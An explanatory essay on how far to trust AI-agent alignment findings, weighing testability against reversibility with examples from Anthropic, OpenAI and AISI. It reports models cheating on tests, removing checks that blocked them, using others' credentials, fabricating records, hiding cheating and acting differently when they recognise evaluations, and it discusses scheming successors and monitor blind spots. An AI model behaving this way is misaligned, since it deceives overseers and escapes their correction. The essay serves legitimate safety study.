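# Weighing testability against reversibility when trusting automated alignment findings

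## What are automated alignment findings, and why sort them by two properties?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested beforehand. Alignment researchers compare ways of training models, write tests for dishonesty or sabotage, and study what happens inside a model while it works. In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of this work. The agents are language models that run code, carry out experiments and write up results over many steps, while people set the targets and judge the output.

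The usual argument for automating alignment research is that human researchers alone may be too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on a small number of human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time unless developers slow down a good deal. He lists many ways the automation could fail but thinks people should try very hard at it anyway.

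A finding is a claim that such research produces and that someone might rely on when making a decision. Weak-to-strong training supplies an example. It is a laboratory stand-in for the day when people must supervise an AI more capable than they are: a weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those imperfect labels. Researchers score the result by the "performance gap recovered":

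(student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. With invented numbers, if the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 84%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the weak model and the ceiling, or 0.8. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that humans devised this metric and AI agents already optimise against it. Suppose that agents report a finding that a new training recipe reaches 0.8. The developer would use this finding to decide whether to train the next model with the recipe on tasks where human graders can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the recipe works only on the tasks in the experiment, the developer may end up with a model that has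 learned the graders' mistakes, and could not have detected this from the score.

The score here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly. Researchers who work on capabilities seldom have this problem, since they can train a model, run the benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model misbehaves once people depend on it, but they can't safely test this. So they measure something else and judge how far the result carries over to real use. Bowkis and colleagues class much of that judging as hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

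### More research than people can read

The most detailed recent figures on the scale of AI-run research are self-reported by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. At level 3 the AI does large pieces under close direction, and more than 90% of the work is at that level or above. None of it has reached level 5. In August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.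 Anthropic built the index from its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The 26% covers all AI research and development, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of what it used for AI-driven research. If the first total includes the second, safety work relied on agents about twice as heavily as the company's research did overall. This is only a hint that the alignment share is higher, because the data cover one week and Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure of attention to safety.

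The only close outside examination has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's own figures point in the same direction, though they measure the share of work that Claude leads rather than the rate of progress. Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development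 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the ground that the details would help others go faster.

The time people have for reading has not grown as fast as the output of AI agents. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), another of the company's own studies. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Among engineers, human code review has become the constraint, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits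 the overall speed.

Automated monitoring does some of the review, but its purpose is to catch agents doing something dangerous. One Anthropic system checks agents' activity after the fact and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. Such a system may not flag an agent that honestly runs a badly designed experiment and reports the wrong conclusion.

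People therefore have to choose which findings to check closely. Starting with the ones most likely to be false is difficult because that likelihood is unusually hard to estimate for work by AI agents. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss, and Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the work could pass extensive human checks and still be badly wrong. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model under test that it is being tested. Measured failure rates exist mainly for contrived cases. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, tried to cheat on tests in 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to complete. That rate is alarming, but it is of little use for estimating how often an ordinary research result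 is wrong.

It is often easier to work out what would follow if a finding were false.

### Testability and reversibility

Testability covers whether anyone can expose a false finding, how soon, how reliably and at what risk. The definition includes risk because some tests can cause the harm they are meant to check for. Releasing a model to learn whether it is dangerous, for example, is a reckless test. The detection delay is the time between relying on a false finding and recognising that it is false. It can be an afternoon, if rerunning a benchmark is enough to expose the error, or many years.

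Reversibility is how far people can undo the consequences of relying on a false finding after discovering that it is false. These consequences can outlast the decision to rely on it. For example, a company that withdraws a model in minutes still can't take back the advice the model gave last month. "Loss if false" is the total harm from the mistake, including harm before detection and the resources spent on repair. A long detection delay usually increases this loss, and so does poor reversibility, even when the delay is short.

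Testability and reversibility are each familiar ideas. Combining them in a grid is a synthesis, since no published method appears to score alignment findings on both at once. The four entries are illustrations, and both properties vary by degree, although the grid draws sharp lines between cells.

| | Consequences mostly easy to undo | Consequences hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **An error would show quickly** | A fix for flattery, measured on a benchmark | A claim that a model's weights are safe to publish |
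| **An error would show slowly, or only at grave risk** | An interpretability theory, used only to choose the next experiment | A claim that a much more capable successor is not scheming |

Chatbots tend to flatter their users, agreeing with bad ideas and praising weak work. Agents might find a change to the training data that halves flattery on a benchmark, and the developer might ship it. If the benchmark was misleading, users will still get flattery, but complaints and new tests will show this within days or weeks, and the developer can restore the old version. Some people will have acted on bad advice in the meantime, but the loss is small and stops growing.

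A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Suppose agents conclude that a model's safeguards will survive such alteration, and the developer publishes the weights because of this finding. Outsiders may break the safeguards within days. Discovering the error that quickly can warn people and inform the next release, but the developer can't recall the published weights, because copies are already on machines it doesn't control.

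The interpretability theory is the reverse case. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, and a theory in this area might hold that models store their goals in a certain form. It may take years to find out whether the theory is right. As long as researchers use it only to decide which experiment to run next, a false theory wastes only effort and computing time. The luminiferous aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, was a similar case in physics. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether to show how long a scientific community can be mistaken, but an idea of that kind does little harm while it remains untested.

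In the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI agents studies how to align the next one. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence to judge how likely the next model is to be safe. If the assessment looks good enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. Testing the model's safety directly would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. A false claim that the model is safe could therefore lead the developer to release a model that is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) before anyone notices. It would also corrupt the evidence about every later generation.

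People disagree about how dangerous such a system would be, as the paper acknowledges, and about how much one can learn without a direct test. Carlsmith, who is more hopeful on the second question, thinks that studying how models behave on tasks people can check could reveal a great deal about the tasks they can't, provided that researchers can rule scheming out or set it aside. That condition matters a great deal when the claim being assessed is itself about scheming.

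Discussions of the subject often contrast most fields, where people notice their mistakes and correct them without too much harm, with advanced AI, where an error may stay hidden until it has done terrible damage. The contrast is sound, but it covers only the flattery fix, which is high in both testability and reversibility, and the successor, which is low in both. The published weights and the interpretability theory are each high in one property and low in the other.

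Someone who sorted by testability alone would group the weights claim with the flattery fix, because outsiders could soon expose an error in either, and might accept both. They would also group the interpretability theory with the successor claim, and use scarce expert hours on an idea that would waste only a few experiments if it failed. Someone who sorted by reversibility alone would treat the weights and the successor alike, although a developer who is unsure about the weights can invite outsiders to attack the model under controlled access before publishing anything. No equally direct trial of the successor is available at a tolerable risk. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, which is a reasonable guide to which work to give to agents. Whether to act on a particular result also depends on what happens if the check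 comes too late.

### The use decides the cell

Where each of these findings belongs in the grid depends on how it is used. The interpretability theory is harmless while it guides experiments, but it carries the risks of the bottom right-hand cell once a developer cites it as a reason to believe that a successor isn't scheming, even if the evidence for it hasn't changed. The flattery fix becomes harder to reverse if the developer lets the repaired model grade training data for later models, because restoring the old version doesn't fix models that have already learned from those grades. A developer can also make its use of a finding easier to reverse. If it believes that a model's safeguards are sound, it can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, where it can cut off access.

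The same is true of the weak-to-strong recipe. On small models in a laboratory, a mistaken score of 0.8 can be corrected with a rerun. If the recipe were used to train a system whose answers nobody can grade, the same mistake might do far more harm, and the score would look the same. Errors in metrics are especially likely to become more serious as their use changes. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents at some point to propose their own alignment metrics, and a flaw in one of those would spread to all the later work that optimises against it, including work its first reviewers did not anticipate. A reviewer who has classed a theory as harmless therefore has to review it again if a safety assessment starts to cite it.

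## How fast and how safely can a finding be tested?

Suppose agents report that a monitoring program catches 99% of a model's attempts to sabotage code. A researcher can check this by planting known acts of sabotage and counting how many the program flags. This test takes an afternoon, and it is safe because the planted sabotage stays on an isolated computer. But it may not be reliable, since a model trying to do damage might choose methods the researcher didn't think to plant. Running such a model on the company's real systems would test the monitor much better, but it would be far too dangerous.

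Averaging the four parts of testability (existence, speed, reliability and safety) into one score would be a mistake. The monitoring finding does well on every part except reliability, but a fast, safe test is of little use if it can't expose the error. The parts also conflict, because a test usually becomes more reliable as it gets closer to real use, but often also becomes slower or more dangerous.

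### Safe tests and direct tests

Charlie Griffin describes this conflict between directness and safety in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (April 2026), a note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). He calls a test direct if it measures the outcome people care about. Testing a new drug on patients is very direct but can kill them if the drug fails, while testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about what it does to a person.

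People who work on capabilities have many options between these extremes. Griffin imagines a developer who trains an AI to be economically productive by rewarding it for growing a virtual trading wallet, a real trading wallet, or the value of a company by any legal means. Each target is more direct than the one before and carries more financial or legal risk. But the risk can rise gradually, and even with a whole company at stake, an irresponsible developer might still get some useful feedback. Vague tasks often have measurable consequences too. It's hard to judge whether a document about company culture is good, but its effect may eventually show up in profits. Similarly, a good research idea should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that the feedback itself isn't what makes training such an AI dangerous, and he accepts that the AI could turn out misaligned.

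The most direct test in alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), observe the resulting catastrophe and then correct the model. Nobody can safely run that experiment, which is why Griffin calls some alignment tasks "unsafe to verify". The safe alternatives are indirect, so their results can mislead. For example, a developer could reward agents for research that looks good to human evaluators, but that research could still be wrong.

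Medicine uses animal studies and small trials to get from results in a lab dish to treating patients. For Griffin, the main question is whether alignment has anything similar. Testing techniques on today's models is a partial substitute. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. How much researchers can learn from these models about far more capable ones depends partly on how smoothly capabilities grow. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has been very continuous so far, with smaller gaps between more frequent releases. If that continues, each model should be a reasonable stand-in for the next, which would make many findings easier to test. But even if capabilities grow smoothly, a model can become able to do catastrophic harm for the first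 time.

### What kind of check is available?

For some research there is no experiment to run, safe or otherwise. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate the work.

In "number-go-up" research, the test is whether a precise measure improved. Much capabilities research is of this kind, such as work to reduce a model's errors in predicting internet text. Alignment researchers also have such measures, including how often a model cheats or flatters its users.

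In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because mathematicians can check proofs reliably, and he thinks a lot of alignment research belongs here too. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists and physicists because they can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and their experiments run at the speed of computers.

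"Conceptual research" is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, he includes overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record in conceptual research, since disagreements in these fields are widespread and seldom go away.

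The AISI paper by Bowkis and colleagues sorts tasks by how well people can judge the result. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether someone has succeeded. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could say exactly what makes an image an image of a bus, but they recognise one reliably. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers who share a blind spot will all approve the same error, whereas they could correct one another if their mistakes were random.

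Both schemes count the overall safety assessment among the difficult cases, but they disagree about the weak-to-strong score. Raising the score is number-go-up research, which Carlsmith thinks is the easiest kind to evaluate. Calculating it is also a crisp task, but deciding whether a high score means anything for a much stronger model is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues find such judgements in a lot of work that looks crisp. For example, an agent that searches a model for weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a suitable setting, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the result.

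The schemes also differ on how well people evaluate normal science. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record, while Bowkis and colleagues think scientists' judgement has often been poor and that repeated testing corrected it. The history supports both views, and Carlsmith gives experiments much of the credit. In practice, they disagree about how far to trust a reviewer who has to judge an alignment experiment before later experiments can correct that judgement.

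Some conceptual research may be fairly easy to supervise. Carlsmith points out that philosophers who disagree about the big questions still often agree on whether an objection is forceful. An agent's claim to have found a gap in a safety argument might therefore be easy to judge, even though no experiment can test it.

Carlsmith's scheme is most useful for judging whether a test exists, and AISI's for judging whether people would notice an error in the result. A test clearly exists for a weak-to-strong score, but people may still miss an error in it.

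### Findings that time will settle

Often a finding is hard to check today but will be easier to check later. In a year, anyone will be able to verify a forecast about next year's models. Carlsmith makes this point about futurism, where a true answer exists but isn't available when people have to judge the work. Conceptual research can become testable too. Deceptive AI was a mostly theoretical subject for years, but researchers can now test some of the old hypotheses on real models.

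Other findings have no such date. Experts may still disagree in ten years about whether a research agenda was any good, or whether an interpretability theory describes anything real. A developer can sometimes give such a finding a date by asking for dated predictions. For example, the developer could ask an agent with a theory of how models store their goals which experiments should succeed by the summer if the theory is right, and which should fail.

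Sometimes there's no need to wait for new results. Carlsmith suggests training AIs only on information up to a certain date and then comparing their forecasts with what happened next. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test using research projects that people completed after an agent's training data ends. These tests measure an agent's judgement on questions with known answers. They are weaker evidence about its judgement on new kinds of questions, where developers often most want help.

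### How many uses would expose a flaw?

When people use a finding regularly, they can estimate the detection delay. Suppose that a flaw appears in a fraction p of uses, and that a person or a monitor recognises it with probability q when it appears. Each use then exposes the flaw with probability pq and fails to expose it with probability 1 − pq. The chance that n uses in a row all fail to expose it is (1 − pq)^n. This makes the chance of catching the flaw within n uses:

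1 − (1 − pq)^n

For 95% confidence, (1 − pq)^n has to fall to 0.05. When pq is small, this takes about 3/(pq) uses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

The delay can vary from days to decades. Suppose a system is used 10,000 times a day. If a flaw appears in one use in 1,000 and monitors recognise it one time in ten, reaching 95% confidence takes about 30,000 uses, or three days. If the flaw appears in one use in a million and monitors recognise it one time in a hundred, it takes about 300 million uses, or 82 years. A service with 10 million uses a day would reach that total in a month. Popular products therefore expose rare flaws far sooner than internal research tools do, but by then the flaws have also reached many more people.

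Findings that support infrequent decisions may never be used often enough to reveal their flaws. Suppose a method for assessing successors goes wrong one time in ten, and everybody notices each error immediately. We would still need to assess about 30 successors to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

OpenAI has tried something close to this calculation on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and AI graders measured how often known kinds occurred. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For GPT-5.4, the researchers expected to be able to detect a new kind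 of misbehaviour at a threshold of about three cases in 100,000. By the formula above, 95% confidence of catching something that rare takes about 100,000 conversations if the audit never misses a case, and about a million if it detects one case in ten. The paper also treats sample size and the audit's sensitivity as separate questions.

The results were mixed. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which it predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.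 The researchers attributed this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

The formula has a similar weakness, because it treats p and q as the same for every use. A monitor that recognises a tenth of all errors might catch one type every time and another type never. For the type it never catches, q is zero, and no amount of use will expose the flaw. This is especially worrying for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people tend to miss the same errors.

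OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may need prolonged observation and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. One of the company's responses is, in effect, to raise p by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to modify tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. A search like this could find in days a flaw that ordinary use might not reveal for years, if the auditors can create the situation in which it appears.

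### Situations that no test contains

Developers can't safely test for the most dangerous flaws. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He divides the situations an AI might meet into safe and dangerous inputs. On a dangerous input, the AI has a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, such as escaping human control, and people are relying on it not to. Developers can train and test the AI only on safe inputs. They then have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, and they may not get another attempt if it doesn't.

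In the formula, p is zero in every test, though not in the world, so the developer has no chance of catching the flaw however many tests it runs. A million clean results are reassuring only if there is some independent reason to think the model behaves the same way when the danger is real.

Some tests would be safe but are impossible to run. Carlsmith asks how an AI would behave if someone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge. A tester who doesn't have the factors can't show them to the AI. Safe tests also become rarer as models become more capable, unless developers get better at restricting what the models can do. A system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on a computer with ordinary security.

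Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. Developers also need an AI to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. If a model behaves well on its first dangerous inputs, that is meaningful evidence about the approach, though each new set of dangerous inputs is another attempt with no room for error.

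The comparison with Bob seems too generous. People know a great deal about how friends behave when they have the chance to hurt each other, but they have no such record for a new kind of AI. Carlsmith argues more convincingly that researchers could build such a record by observing a model in a vast range of safe situations, varying one detail at a time and studying how its behaviour changes between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Like his other hopes for studying behaviour, this depends on ruling out scheming.

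### Models that recognise tests

Even without a secret plan, a model may behave differently in a test if it can tell the test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note that frontier models can often do this. Their benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, measures how well models recognise evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise.

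Models appear to be getting better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in September 2025 that the Anthropic model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. For newer models, Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to look for awareness that a model doesn't express. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, these tools' readings linked a specific choice by the model to its treating the situation as a test. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 13%, which counts only awareness the model expressed. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage that thezvi quotes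 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

It is less clear how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2. The fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test, and there is some evidence for this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from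 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to recognising artificial scenarios, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Transformer notes that even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models respected warnings they came across while working, both in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6%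 to 23.5% of real ones.

This seems to be because many of the models misunderstood the test. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this experimentally. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This may also help explain the Fable result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark. The OpenAI study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately.

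A test score can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and a developer can't correct for this by assuming that models always behave worse in real use. The score may still be useful for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking alone can't support a finding that "the new model respects warnings 95% of the time."

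More realistic tests help keep models from recognising that they are being tested. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, which started from real conversations, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real use. Agents are harder to test realistically because the simulation has to invent the responses of the tools they use, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the test. Testing how a model would handle an opportunity to cause a catastrophe is harder still, since the opportunity has to be fake and the model has to believe it is real. An environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a test can become less reliable even if nobody changes it.

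## When can the damage from a false finding be undone?

When a false finding passes its tests and a developer acts on it, the loss depends partly on what people can undo. The developer may need to withdraw a model that it released because of the finding, and may want to repair the harm that the model has already done. It may also have to redo later work that relied on the finding, such as models trained with a method that doesn't work, or safety tests built on a wrong conclusion.

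Deployment is usually the easiest of these to reverse if the developer runs the model on servers it controls. In mid-2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back the next day. No research error was involved, but the episode shows that a company can switch off a hosted model for all users and later restore it.

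Withdrawing a model prevents further use, but it doesn't always undo the effects the model has already had. For example, someone may have quit a job on its advice, or a second model may have been trained on its answers and will keep what it learned.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but considerable damage remained. This is an example of reversal but not of automated research, because people designed the update and decided to release it. However, they relied on misleading test results that favored the new version, much as a developer might rely on a finding from AI agents.

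The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings sometimes favour sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

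Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the positive results. A suitable test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

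OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, and the whole episode lasted about five.

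Even so, many people could have used the update in that time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company could restore the old model, but it couldn't take back the update's replies or undo anything people had done because of them.

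Nobody knows how much harm this caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. Their investigation covers a much longer period and several versions of the chatbot, so these cases can't be attributed to the April update alone.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had just described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company corrected the worst of the fault within days, but it didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Some users then complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Withdrawing a model can hurt people who have come to depend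 on it, and that harm is part of the damage from a false finding.

### Faults that pass to later models

A fault in OpenAI's models shows how a mistake can survive in later work. The models had started to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. The reward signal used to train this personality favoured metaphors with creatures in them. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

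The habit spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality. As mentions of goblins became more common in "Nerdy" answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Developers also reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, which can reinforce a habit or spread it further.

OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI never offered the "Nerdy" personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, that tells the model to avoid them. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model,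 and users can bring the goblins back by deleting the instruction.

The goblin habit was harmless, and it came from ordinary product training that involved no automated alignment research. A more serious habit, such as hiding mistakes from users, could spread in the same way. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern clearly in November 2025 and found the cause about four months later, when the next model was already in training. If developers start training new models more often, a four-month delay will affect more models.

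To undo later work, a developer first has to find out which models and tests depended on the mistake. Tests are easy to overlook. Suppose that agents wrongly conclude that an internal pattern always appears when a model lies, and a colleague builds a lie detector from this finding. Even if the agents later retract it, the detector will keep clearing dishonest models until someone remembers what it was based on. Each further finding that relies on the mistaken one adds to the work that has to be redone.

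### When is correction fast enough?

A developer that plans to correct mistakes as it goes needs to know how much damage can happen before each correction. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this precise by calling a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long time matters. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they try, people can keep collecting data and retraining them, and their behaviour will change before anything irreversible happens.

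In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions, responding to each input x[1], x[2], … x[T] with an output y[1], y[2], … y[T]. To work out how much harm a particular output does, Christiano imagines that the AI gives this output and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. Under this assumption, ρ (rho) is the most that the choice of any one output can change the final result. It therefore includes only the damage that later decisions wouldn't repair, plus whatever is lost in repairing the rest.

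The latency, k, is the delay, counted in decisions, before a correction takes effect. The developer can train the AI on everything that happened up to decision t in time for decision t + k. If k is 100, the AI makes about 100 more decisions before it has learned from the latest one.

Christiano's target is for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than:

O(ρk√T)

The O means that the shortfall can be some fixed multiple of ρk√T, and the examples here take that multiple to be one.

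Suppose, for illustration, that the worst decision costs £5 and k is 100. The damage possible before a correction is ρk, or £500. Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000, so the target allows a total loss of £500,000, or an average of 50p per decision. If every decision were as bad as possible, the loss would be £5 million. Over 100 million decisions, the permitted total rises to £5 million, but the average falls to 5p. The AI can still behave badly for a while whenever its circumstances change, but these periods affect the average less as the number of decisions grows.

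Since the target depends on ρ multiplied by k, halving the delay has the same effect as halving the damage per decision. In the example, either change reduces the permitted loss over a million decisions to £250,000. A developer that can't make a system's individual mistakes less damaging may still be able to notice and correct them sooner.

The delay also determines how long the AI has to run before the target is lower than the largest possible loss. That loss is ρT, and ρk√T is smaller than ρT only when T is greater than k². This takes more than 10,000 decisions if the delay is 100 decisions, and more than 100 million if the delay is 10,000.

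Christiano counts the delay, k, in decisions, so the same number of days can allow very different amounts of damage. Three days is a short time to notice a fault in an internal research tool, but for the GPT-4o update it could include an enormous number of conversations. Heavy use exposes rare flaws sooner, but it also makes k larger for any given number of days.

The target is useless if one decision can be catastrophic. Suppose a single output could destroy everything people value, and let V be its total value. Then ρ is at least V. Since k and √T are each at least one, ρk√T is also at least V, so an AI that destroyed everything would still meet the target. Faster correction doesn't help, because even with a latency of one decision, retraining comes after the catastrophe.

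The damage from a false claim that a successor isn't scheming may be impossible to undo. If the successor is scheming, it may try to corrupt its training or take control of resources, both of which the low-stakes setting rules out. The developer therefore can't justify accepting the claim by planning to retrain the model later, because its ability to do so may depend on the claim being true.

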